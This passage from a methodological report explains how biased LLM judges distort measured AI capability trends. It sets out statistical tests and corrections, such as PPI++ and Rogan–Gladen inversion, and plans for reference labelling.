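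This increase matters if the analyst wants to know whether the judge's errors tend to rise with date among AI models in general. If the analyst only wants to know how wrong one trend line is, and the sample covers every model on it, an error specific to one model is part of the bias rather than noise. The smaller numbers in the table are then a reasonable guide.

Tasks also form clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors whenever an evaluation draws its questions in related groups. If each period has its own tasks, an error on one task affects only one period, and the required number of labels rises as it does for models. If models from every period answer the same tasks, an error on a task that stays constant across periods cancels out. But the judge's drift may differ between tasks, for example if newer models' style raises its scores only on essay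 questions. The test then needs enough different tasks to estimate the average drift, however many answers each task has.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections also make standard errors too small when there are few clusters. It cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate the correlation within clusters. A careful analyst would therefore plan the sample for several plausible values of that correlation.

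### Testing whether the judge's errors depend on the model

If the errors rise with date, their cause affects whether the same bias will appear in later models. One possible cause is differential error, in which the judge scores equally good answers differently depending on which model wrote them.

A permutation test can detect whether the judge's errors depend on the model, without assuming a particular statistical distribution. The analyst groups answers that have the same task and the same true outcome, then shuffles the judge's verdicts among the models within each group. If the errors don't depend on the model, the shuffled data should look like the real data. Suppose three old and three new models all fail a task, and the judge accepts only the new models' answers. Shuffling would produce that result 1 time in 20. It would produce the same result on two such tasks 1 time in 400.

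Li tested the three judges of coding agents with 9,999 shuffles, and for each judge the real verdicts varied more between agents than in any shuffle. The evidence was weaker on web tasks, where 5 of 14 language-model evaluators failed the test after a correction for the number of tests. In customer service, each agent had attempted every task four times, and Li kept those attempts together when shuffling because the judge's errors on them were probably related.

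The test's result also depends on which statistic the analyst compares between the real and shuffled data. If a judge accepts more of a model's wrong answers but fewer of its right ones, the two errors can offset each other in the overall acceptance rate, so Li added a statistic that counts them separately. For a trend, the natural choice is the slope of acceptance on release date within the groups. A judge that is equally inaccurate for every model has no differential error, so it can pass any version of this test and still compress the scale.

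A simpler test, called McNemar's test, compares an old and a new model on tasks that both failed. Suppose that on 100 such tasks, the judge accepts both answers on 30, neither on 40, only the new model's on 22 and only the old model's on 8. The 70 tasks with matching verdicts don't show which model the judge favours. If the judge favoured neither, the other 30 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur only 1.6% of the time. The same test on tasks that both models solved compares how often the judge accepts their correct answers.

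In Li's data on web agents, this test found different false-acceptance rates in 26.7% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5% or fewer. But the test leaves out the tasks that only one model solved, which account for the whole difference between the models' success rates. Judges also did worse on those tasks, accepting 21.8% of the failed attempts, compared with 13.0% on tasks that both models failed.

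Regression can test several suspected causes of bias at once. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that human and LLM marks reflect the same underlying quality, but that features such as length or formatting can also shift the LLM's marks. Their method estimates the size of each shift and tests whether it is zero, without assuming that the gaps between adjacent marks are equal. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a similar approach, which models scores as a function of the grader and the model that wrote the answer.

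An analyst could add release date to either kind of statistical model. If the drift disappears once the regression includes answer length, the judge may be giving newer AI models higher scores because their answers are longer. This would not prove that length is the cause, since other features of the answers may have changed too.

### Top marks and planted answers

The share of answers that receive the top mark in each period is easy to check and requires no labels. If it rises from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2026, a ceiling may be flattening the recent part of the trend. The labelled sample can help show whether the scale or the judge is causing the problem. If the experts also give the top mark to 60% of recent answers, the scale has too little room. If the judge gives the top mark to 5% of recent answers while the experts give it to 60%, the judge is avoiding the top of the scale.

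Sorting answers by a single human mark can make even a perfect judge seem to compress the range of scores, so that comparison needs a second rater, as in the essay studies. Planting answers of known quality among the real ones avoids the problem. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges rated one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave only 73.3% of the correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5 without the answer key, compared with 97.5% with it. The study's statistical model of the ratings passed the standard checks on its fit, but these test whether the calculations have settled on a stable result, so they can't detect that the judges confuse right answers with wrong ones.

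Planted answers used to test for drift should resemble the work of each period. An analyst could take correct answers from a 2023 model and a 2026 model, insert a comparable factual error into each, and have the judge mark them with and without the error. If the error lowers the older model's scores by three marks but the newer model's by only one and a half, the judge penalizes mistakes less in the newer style. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes strong models make on their own, so a judge can pass this test and still miss real failures.

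### A high correlation can hide a false trend

AI judges are usually checked by their correlation or agreement with human marks, but correlation doesn't measure how harshly a judge marks. On the long narrative essays in Sunkavalli's study, the best judge's correlation with a human rater was 0.69, higher than the 0.62 between two trained raters. Yet all eleven judges gave those essays lower marks on average than the humans did, by between 1% and almost 25% of the scale.

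A judge's severity biases a slope only when it changes with the date, and a high correlation can hide that change too. Suppose three answers from an old model deserve 4, 5 and 6, and three from a new model deserve 5, 6 and 7. A judge marks the old answers correctly but gives each new one an extra mark. The correlation between its marks and the correct ones is 0.94, and within each model it is 1. But the judge's marks show a gain of two when the true gain is one.

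Rank correlations across models have the same weakness. Li's coding judges ranked the 35 agents much as the automatic tests did, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79, but overstated the average upgrade by nearly half. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.916 out of 1. Across 300 matched combinations of model and question, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, which came from another model.

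### Rescoring old answers tests only the judge's stability

To monitor a judge for changes, evaluators often have it rescore a frozen set of old answers. In *Who Drifted*, Li proves that only a change in the judge can shift the scores on such a set, so the set is good at detecting an unannounced update. For the same reason, the set cannot detect errors caused by new kinds of answers, a limit that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (by a different Li) points out.

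For example, a judge might accept 20% of the incorrect answers in a frozen set from 2023 every time it rescores them, but accept 45% of the incorrect answers from a 2026 model. Rescoring the frozen set would not reveal this difference. Only labels on the new answers would.

### Agreement between judges

Fitting the trend again with a second judge's scores is an easy way to check for bias, but it can't rule bias out. Each judge's slope is the true slope plus that judge's bias, so the difference between two judges' slopes is the difference between their biases. If both judges scored the same answers and their slopes differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is biased. If the slopes agree, the biases are similar, but both could be large.

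AI judges share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges were independent. Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so judges may do better on clearer questions.

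Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. *Large Language Models* describes a test in which five OpenAI models labelled financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine different prompts. When the researchers related these labels to stock returns, changing the model or the prompt altered both the size and the direction of the estimated effects. This showed, without any human labels, that some of the machine labels were unreliable. An analyst can test a capability trend in the same way by refitting it with several judges and prompts, but needs reference labels to learn which slope is closest to the truth.

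### When a test finds no bias

A test with few labels can miss a large bias. The false-positive rates of Crayton's scorer varied more than tenfold between prompts, yet a test for differences between them was not significant (p = 0.105). Only 20 to 38 responses per prompt were true negatives, the cases where a false positive is possible. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 292 true negatives per prompt.

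Even hundreds of tasks may be too few to detect the bias when two models perform similarly. With 250 tasks, Li's test had an 80% chance of detecting differential error in a typical comparison of coding agents only if the error was at least about 8.4 percentage points. Half of the true differences between versions were smaller than 5 points.

The confidence interval for the error slope is more useful than a result of "not significant". With 50 independent labels and the same spread of errors and dates as in the table, the interval extends almost 0.5 marks a year on either side of the estimate. If the estimated bias is 0.1 marks a year and the judged trend is 0.9, the true trend could be from about 0.3 to 1.3, even before allowing for uncertainty in the judged trend.

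To support a claim that the bias is negligible, the analyst should set a limit on tolerable bias in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 marks a year on either side of the estimate takes about 1,150 independent labels, and even then the interval would fit within a limit of 0.1 only if the estimated bias were almost exactly zero.

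## Can reference labels correct the slope?

Reference labels can correct the slope if they come from a random sample of the answers in every period. The correction then removes the judge's bias on average, whatever caused it. The precision of the result depends mostly on the number of labels, because using a typical judge only slightly reduces the number needed. Labels on older models are not a safe substitute for labels on newer ones, and a correction based on the older models can give a slope much further from the truth than the raw judge scores would.

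### Inverting the judge's error rates

With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judged success rate is FPR + J × p, where p is the true success rate. Solving for p gives

true success rate = (judged success rate − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues adapted it for LLM judges. The analyst labels some answers as correct or incorrect, estimates TPR as the share of correct answers the judge accepts and FPR as the share of incorrect answers it accepts, and puts both estimates into the formula.

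Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.6. Judged success rates of 54% and 60% then correspond to true rates of 40% and 50%, so a judged gain of 6 points is a true gain of 10 points. If the error rates stay the same throughout a trend, the correction divides the judged slope by J.

The method assumes that J is positive and that the error rates in the labelled sample also hold for the answers being corrected. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased even when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the rest. Error rates measured once can therefore be reused for later models only if the judge's error rates are the same on those models' answers.

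The estimated error rates bring uncertainty of their own. In large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

where q is the judged success rate, n is the number of answers the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the labelled sample. Marking more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² means that a judge with half the Youden index gives four times the variance, other things being equal.

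When the judge above scores a model that is right half the time and the analyst has 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side of the estimate, even with unlimited judge scores. If the 200 labels were a random sample of that model's answers, the analyst could ignore the judge and average the labels, and the interval would extend only 7 points. Lee and colleagues identify other combinations of error rates and success rates for which the judge does help.

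### Calibrating marks

Sunkavalli compared three ways of converting a judge's graded marks to the human scale. An offset subtracts the judge's average error from every mark. A linear conversion also stretches or squeezes the marks. Distribution matching replaces each mark with the human mark at the same percentile.

Sunkavalli fitted each conversion on 100 human-scored Portuguese essays and tested it on 400 others, repeating this for 200 random splits. The error measure was the root mean square error on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the judges.

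| Conversion | Typical error on new essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| Offset | 160 points |
| Line | 154 points |
| Matched distribution | 178 points |

The difference between the offset and the line was too small to establish which is better. Matching the distribution did worse because it has more to estimate and fitted chance features of the 100 essays. An offset needs few labels, and ten essays were enough to reduce the error to 167 points. No method brought the error close to zero, because the judges' scores also differed from the human scores in ways that varied from essay to essay. With a pass mark of 600, an offset reduced the share of all essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

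These figures measure errors on individual essays, and a method that reduces those errors may not make an estimated trend more accurate. For example, adding the same constant to every score can reduce the errors but doesn't change the slope.

Fitting a line that relates the judge's marks to the reference marks can change the estimated slope, but the result depends on how the analyst fits it. Suppose the judge's marks and the reference marks both have a variance of 1 in the labelled sample. Suppose also that the judge has a λ of 0.7 and no drift, and that the true slope is 1 mark a year. The judged slope is then 0.7 marks a year.

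| How the analyst fits the line | Multiplier applied to judge marks | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of the reference mark from the judge mark | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Same average and spread as the reference marks | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Dividing by λ to undo the compression | 1.43 | 1.00 |

The line that best predicts individual marks gives the worst slope because it pulls uncertain marks towards the average, compressing them a second time. Dividing by λ works here, but random errors in a single set of human marks would make the estimate of λ too small and the corrected slope too steep.

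Dividing by λ also magnifies drift. The judged slope is λβ + γ, so the corrected slope is β + γ/λ. If the same judge also added 0.3 marks for each later year of release, the judged slope would happen to equal the true slope of 1.0, and the correction would raise it to 1.43.

### Correcting the slope with labelled errors

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids both problems because it estimates the slope of the errors directly, without a model of how the judge errs. It has three steps:

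1. Regress all the judge scores on release date.
2. In the labelled sample, regress Y − S, the reference score minus the judge score, on release date.
3. Add the two slopes.

The second regression estimates the negative of the slope of the judge's errors, so adding this estimate removes the bias given by the slope identity.

In the following example, a judge marks 1,000 answers from each year and experts mark a random 50 of them.

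| Year | Average judge score, all answers | Average of Y − S, labelled answers | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.2 |
| 2025 | 6.6 | −0.4 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |

The judge scores rise by 0.80 marks a year and the correction rises by 0.32, so the corrected slope is 1.12 marks a year. Fitting a line to the corrected averages gives the same slope. The correction applies a separate offset to each year. A single offset of −0.5 for all four years would have left the slope at 0.80.

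*Large Language Models*, by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, recommends this two-regression method for any study that uses language-model labels as the outcome. They tested it on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by topic. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills, had a language model label all of them, and revealed the human labels for a random 250. They then estimated how a bill's topic was related to other facts about it, such as whether its sponsor was a Democrat.

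The raw language-model labels gave substantially biased estimates in most of the regressions. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. They were always more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The results were similar with 125 human labels.

The method also protects against researchers choosing a judge or prompt because it gives the slope they want. Different judges may give very different raw slopes, but after correction they all estimate the slope of the same reference scores. This holds even if the judge changed partway through the trend, provided that the same judge scored the labelled and unlabelled answers within each period. However, any flaws in the reference and any flattening near the top of the scale still affect the corrected slope.

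### Why the labels have to be random

PPI needs a random labelled sample, just as the test for bias does. Suppose the judge overrates doubtful answers by one mark and scores all others correctly. If doubtful answers rise from 10% of all answers in 2023 to 40% in 2026, the judge's average error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 marks, which adds 0.1 marks a year to the slope. An analyst who sent only the doubtful answers to experts would find an error of one mark in both years and conclude that the slope needed no correction.

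Design-based supervised learning, a method developed by Egami and colleagues, lets the analyst label some answers more often than others by giving every answer an adjusted score:

adjusted score = S + (Y − S)/π for a labelled answer, and S for any other

where π is the known probability that the analyst would label that answer. The analyst then regresses the adjusted scores on release date. If an answer has a 10% chance of being labelled and the judge gives it an 8 when it deserves a 6, its adjusted score is −12 when labelled and 8 otherwise. Neither number makes sense as a mark, but their average, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 6.

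Every answer needs some chance of being labelled. If experts never see answers above a certain length, for example, no weighting can reveal how the judge errs on those answers.

### How much weight to give the judge

A poor judge can make the PPI estimate less precise than one from the reference labels alone. PPI replaces the scatter in the reference scores with the scatter in Y − S, which is larger if the judge's scores are only weakly correlated with the reference scores.

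PPI++, a later version of the method, adds a weight w to prevent this:

corrected slope = slope of Y in the labelled sample + w × (slope of S in the unlabelled answers − slope of S in the labelled sample)

With w = 0 the estimator uses only the labels, and with w = 1 it is ordinary PPI. If the labelled answers are chosen at random, the two slopes of S are equal on average, so their difference adds no bias at any fixed weight. The difference also helps cancel chance errors. For example, if the labelled answers from 2026 happen to be unusually good, their judge scores will tend to be unusually high, and the difference between the slopes reflects how much higher they are.

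The weight w that gives the smallest variance is about the within-period ratio Cov(Y, S)/Var(S) multiplied by the unlabelled share of the answers. This ratio is how many marks the reference score tends to change when the judge score changes by one. Analysts estimate w from the labelled sample.

The table extends the example above, with 200 labels and 3,800 unlabelled answers. It shows the half-width of the 95% interval for the slope, assuming that both kinds of mark have a standard deviation of 2 within each year.

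| Method | Correlation of 0.72 between judge and reference | Correlation of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
| PPI | ±0.19 | ±0.32 |
| PPI++ | ±0.18 (w = 0.68) | ±0.24 (w = 0.21) |

With the better judge, both methods improve on the labels alone. With the worse one, ordinary PPI widens the interval by more than a quarter, while PPI++ gives the judge little weight and stays close to the labels-only result. (These intervals treat the answers as independent and cover only the models on this trend line.)

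### Error-rate inversion or PPI?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches for pass-or-fail scores when the labels are a random sample of the evaluated answers. They proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight does as well as any standard estimator can.

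The difference in interval width is largest for poor judges. In simulations where the judge was right 60% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Chen and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairs of models, and 10% of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, had these average widths:

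| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.96 wide rules out almost no possible win rates. The raw judge scores were even less useful, because in several cases their intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. But these judges helped little even with PPI++. The 41 to 49 labels in each comparison would give an interval about 0.25 wide without a judge.

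The best weight multiplies every judge mark by the same number, which may suit graded marks less well. If answers marked 9 deserve a 9 on average but answers marked 10 deserve anything from 9 to 15 on a longer scale, no straight line converts one scale to the other. Chen and colleagues simulated a similar case with three judge marks and a continuous reference score. PPI and PPI++ remained valid, but estimating the average reference score separately for each mark gave narrower intervals.

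One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimator over PPI is therefore that its error rates can in principle be estimated from other models' answers. This saves the most labels when new models come out often, but it relies on the judge having the same error rates for every model.

### Borrowing error rates from an older model

Transported calibration uses error rates measured on an old model to correct a new model's scores. In the earlier example, the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both models, but its FPR rises from 0.4 on the old model to 0.6 on the new one.

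| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Judged success rate | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The correction gives the new model a score of (0.75 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.7. The corrected gain is three times the true gain, whereas the gain in raw judge scores was only 1.5 times the true gain.

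Li gives the general result. The new model's judged success rate is FPR(old) + J(old) × p(new) + δ, where δ is the part due to the change in error rates. Subtracting FPR(old) and dividing by J(old) gives p(new) + δ/J(old), so the error in the corrected rate is

δ / J(old)

Here δ is 10 points and J(old) is 0.5, so the error is 20 points. If δ is zero, the correction is exact. Otherwise, it magnifies δ and removes the compression, which in this example offset part of δ. For models of similar ability, there is little compression to remove, so the magnified error dominates.

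On the coding agents, transported calibration raised the average error in the estimated difference between two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. It did worse than the raw judge scores in 59 of 60 comparisons, and in 35% of them the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%. The judges' median Youden indices (J) on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by J multiplied any change in error rates by about three to five.

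Part of this damage came from noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction also divides by J. To separate the two causes, Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent. Transported calibration multiplied the average error by 1.7 for these judges and by 5.2 for the real ones. Changes in the judges' errors between versions therefore explain most of the harm.

The size of the problem varies with the judge and the task. On the subset of patches that Claude Opus 5.5 also judged, transporting its error rates raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On web tasks, the error across 15 evaluators rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In customer service, the errors roughly quadrupled.

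Fiedler found a case in which transported calibration made a wrong ranking look more certain. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
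| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and correcting them with shared error rates roughly doubled or tripled the reversal, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with Youden indices of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. With each model's own error rates, the intervals no longer excluded zero, but they ran from about −64 points to at least +35. PPI++ put the models in the right order but overstated the lead, so even a sound method can struggle when a judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

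Applying the same judge error rates to two models can still bias the comparison between them, even if a check finds no clear difference in those rates. On mathematics questions the two models were almost equally accurate, and the confidence interval for the difference between their Youden indices included zero for both judges. Estimates based on shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded the true difference of +0.3.

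PPI++ has the same problem if its labels come from another model. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if the weight equals 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator with shared error rates. As a judge gets worse, the tuned weight gets smaller, which protects the estimate, but 1/J gets larger.

In a capability trend, transported calibration means measuring the judge's error rates on the first models and applying them to all later ones. The error in the corrected slope is then the slope of δ divided by the first models' J. If judges accept more of the failed work of stronger agents, as they did in Li's study, the corrected trend tends to be too steep.

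### How many labels does a judge save?

When the labels do come from the models under comparison, the correction is valid but the judge often adds little. Li simulated audits of the coding agents in which the analyst labelled 80 random tasks for both versions of an agent. The average 95% intervals for the difference in success rates had these widths:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 14.9 points |
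| PPI | 19.8 points |
| PPI++ | 14.2 points |

PPI++ made the interval about 5% narrower, and ordinary PPI made it a third wider. Choosing more of the tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts didn't help, and the interval was 15.0 points wide. The PPI++ intervals contained the true difference in 94.1% of simulations, while intervals based on raw judge scores contained it in 80.0% of comparisons. With only 20 labelled tasks, the PPI++ intervals contained it only 89.5% of the time, so very small audits can give misleadingly narrow intervals.

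The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between judge and reference scores. With unlimited judge scores, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth 133, and it takes a correlation of 0.71 to make them worth 200.

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can't more than double the effective number of reference labels when it agrees with the reference no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. For example, if a model answers 85% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time, no correction can make an estimate from 100 labels more precise than one from 200 labels alone, however many answers the judge marks. The theorem applies to every unbiased method that uses only the judge's scores and the reference labels, provided that scores are pass-or-fail, agreement is at least 50%, and the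 answers to label are chosen uniformly at random. A similar limit holds for PPI when the judge returns a probability.

The limit does not apply if judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be right more often than the model. Sampling separately within groups of questions can also help a little. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass-or-fail judges, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. Newer judges may do better on the same questions, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

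High agreement between a judge and the reference labels doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the reference labels 95% of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

Comparing two models is harder than estimating one model's success rate. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks that only one version solves, and the judge has to identify which version solved each of them. In the coding study, the correlation between judged and true outcomes averaged about 0.31 for a single agent but 0.21 for the difference between two. With the judge's verdicts, 80 labelled pairs of answers gave as precise an estimate as about 87 labelled pairs would have given alone. Averaging three judges' verdicts would have raised that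 number to about 92, but with three times as many judge calls.

The result was better for the web agents, where PPI++ intervals were 13% narrower than those from labels alone. In the study of congressional bills, the gain was often substantial. A judge saves many labels when it sorts answers much as experts would, as with the topic of a bill, but few when it can't recognise subtle failures. Judges often have this problem with the newest models' open-ended work, which is also the most expensive to label.

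### A labelling plan for a trend

Every period needs labels because the judge's errors can change with each new model. The first and last periods need the most because errors there affect the slope most. If the periods are evenly spaced and the judge's errors have the same spread in each, the best number of labels for correcting a period's average is proportional to that period's distance from the middle of the trend. In a four-year trend with one period per year, the first and last years would each get three times as many labels as each middle year.

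The table compares three ways to spend 320 labels when the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks within each year.

| Labels in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Uncertainty in the slope correction (95%) |
|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | ±0.15 marks a year |
| 120, 40, 40, 120 | ±0.13 marks a year |
| 160, 0, 0, 160 | ±0.11 marks a year, if the errors change in a straight line |

The middle plan is as precise as 400 labels spread evenly. Leaving out the middle years looks even more precise, but then the analyst can't check whether the judge's error changed steadily or jumped when a new judge replaced the old one. A claim that progress has sped up or slowed down depends on the middle years as much as on the ends, so it needs a more even split of the labels.

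Within each period, the analyst should label randomly chosen answers from as many models as possible, preferably on the same tasks for every model. A pilot of about 20 labels per period gives a rough estimate of how much the judge's errors vary and how strongly its scores correlate with the reference labels. The analyst can then estimate roughly how many labels are needed in total. If the correlation is close to zero, the analyst should plan the sample as if there were no judge.

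The same experts should mark old and new answers together, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them. If experts marked the 2023 answers in 2023 and the 2026 answers in 2026, any change in their standards would become part of the corrected slope. When researchers add a new model to the trend, they can check for such a change by mixing some old answers into the new batch.

The newest period should get many labels as soon as it is added, even though it will move towards the middle of the trend as later periods are added. Its labels remain useful after the judge is replaced because they record the score each answer deserved, independently of any judge. The evaluator only has to keep the labelled answers and have the new judge score them along with the other answers that judge is meant to cover.

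## What can be done when reference labels are few or missing?

An analyst with few or no reference labels can average out some of the judge's noise, account for the limits of the scale, and report the range of trend slopes that plausible judge errors would produce. None of these methods detects a bias that all the judges share. Even a modest random sample of labels from each period provides information that no number of judge scores can, and the analyst can use it to correct the slope directly.

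### Repeated scores and panels of judges

Averaging several scores for the same answer reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ. If each of k scores has error variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

Suppose each judge score has error variance σ² and the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ. Averaging five scores reduces the variance to 0.2σ² if ρ = 0, but only to 0.6σ² if ρ = 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, no number of scores can bring it below 0.5σ². In general, averaging k scores reduces the variance as much as averaging k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent scores would, and for positive ρ this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

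Asking the same judge again adds little. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of repeated verdicts, the errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. On an adversarial test of choosing the better of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent votes would not have helped this judge, because when each vote is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single vote. Five independent votes would have produced the right majority only 43% of the time.

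In Sunkavalli's essay study, one or two markings were enough to make a judge's scores highly consistent with its own later scores. But on three of the four sets of English essays, averaging repeated markings did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human.

Using different models as judges helps more, though less than you would expect from the number of judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better answer.

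| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models made the errors less alike, but an evaluator who chose a panel only for its diversity would not have got the most accurate verdicts.

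A panel of judges may not be more accurate than its best member. In Kohli's study, the majority vote of nine judges was correct on 77.7% of one set of sentence pairs, while the best single judge was correct on 84.2%. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

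For a capability trend, the panel's slope is the true slope plus the average of the judges' biases. Averaging therefore removes bias only when the judges' biases point in opposite directions. This happened with the customer-service agents in Li's study, where three judges favoured Claude and the fourth favoured GPT-4o. Accepting a conversation only if at least three of the four judges accepted it reduced the error in the comparison to 0.5 points on the retail tasks. Also accepting two-to-two splits exaggerated Claude's lead by 8.3 points, and an analyst without labels would not have known which rule to use.

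On the coding tasks, the judges mostly erred in the same direction. A single judge's estimate of the difference between two versions was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Taking the majority verdict of three judges raised the average error to 4.3 points, while averaging the probabilities they reported lowered it to 3.0. Differential error remained under both methods.

### Uncertainty from the choice of judge

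A confidence interval based on one judge usually reflects only the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the uncertainty from choosing one judge and one prompt over another. Leaving out the prompt and some smaller terms, the variance of an average score from N items and M judges is

V(items)/N + V(judges)/M + V(items × judges)/(N × M)

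The last term reflects disagreements between judges about particular items. Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but not V(judges)/M, so an interval that omits V(judges)/M becomes too narrow as the number of items grows.

In an analysis of 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Their disagreements about particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how the prompt's wording affected each judge's scores added 12.4%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

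Messing also simulated evaluations with data from Chatbot Arena, using the average over three judges and five prompts as the target value. The usual 95% intervals, based on one judge and one prompt, contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons per sample, less often than with 100. Because the target came from the judges, the simulation tested whether the intervals allow for disagreement between judges, but not whether the judges were right.

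If one judge marks every model in a trend, its overall severity does not affect the slope. Variation in the slope between judges does matter, but Messing's model has no term for judges that are harsher on some evaluated models than on others. An analyst can estimate this variation by fitting the trend separately for each judge. If three judges give slopes of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 marks a year, the average is 0.9 and its standard error is about 0.12. With only three judges, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 1.4, and it does not account for any bias the judges share.

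### Models of the scale

Statistical models can undo some of the distortion from a limited scale. A Tobit model estimates how far above the top mark of 10 the quality of the answers probably is. Suppose 84% of a model's answers get a 10 and quality is normally distributed. Average quality must then be about 11 if the standard deviation is 1, or about 12 if it is 2. The marks below 10 help to estimate the standard deviation, but only 16% of the answers have them, and the result still depends on quality following a normal distribution. A Tobit model with its limit at 10 also doesn't help much if the judge rarely gives more than 9.

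Ordered-response models also estimate the distances between marks. The many-facet Rasch model, long used in educational testing, also includes the severity of each judge. In a simple form,

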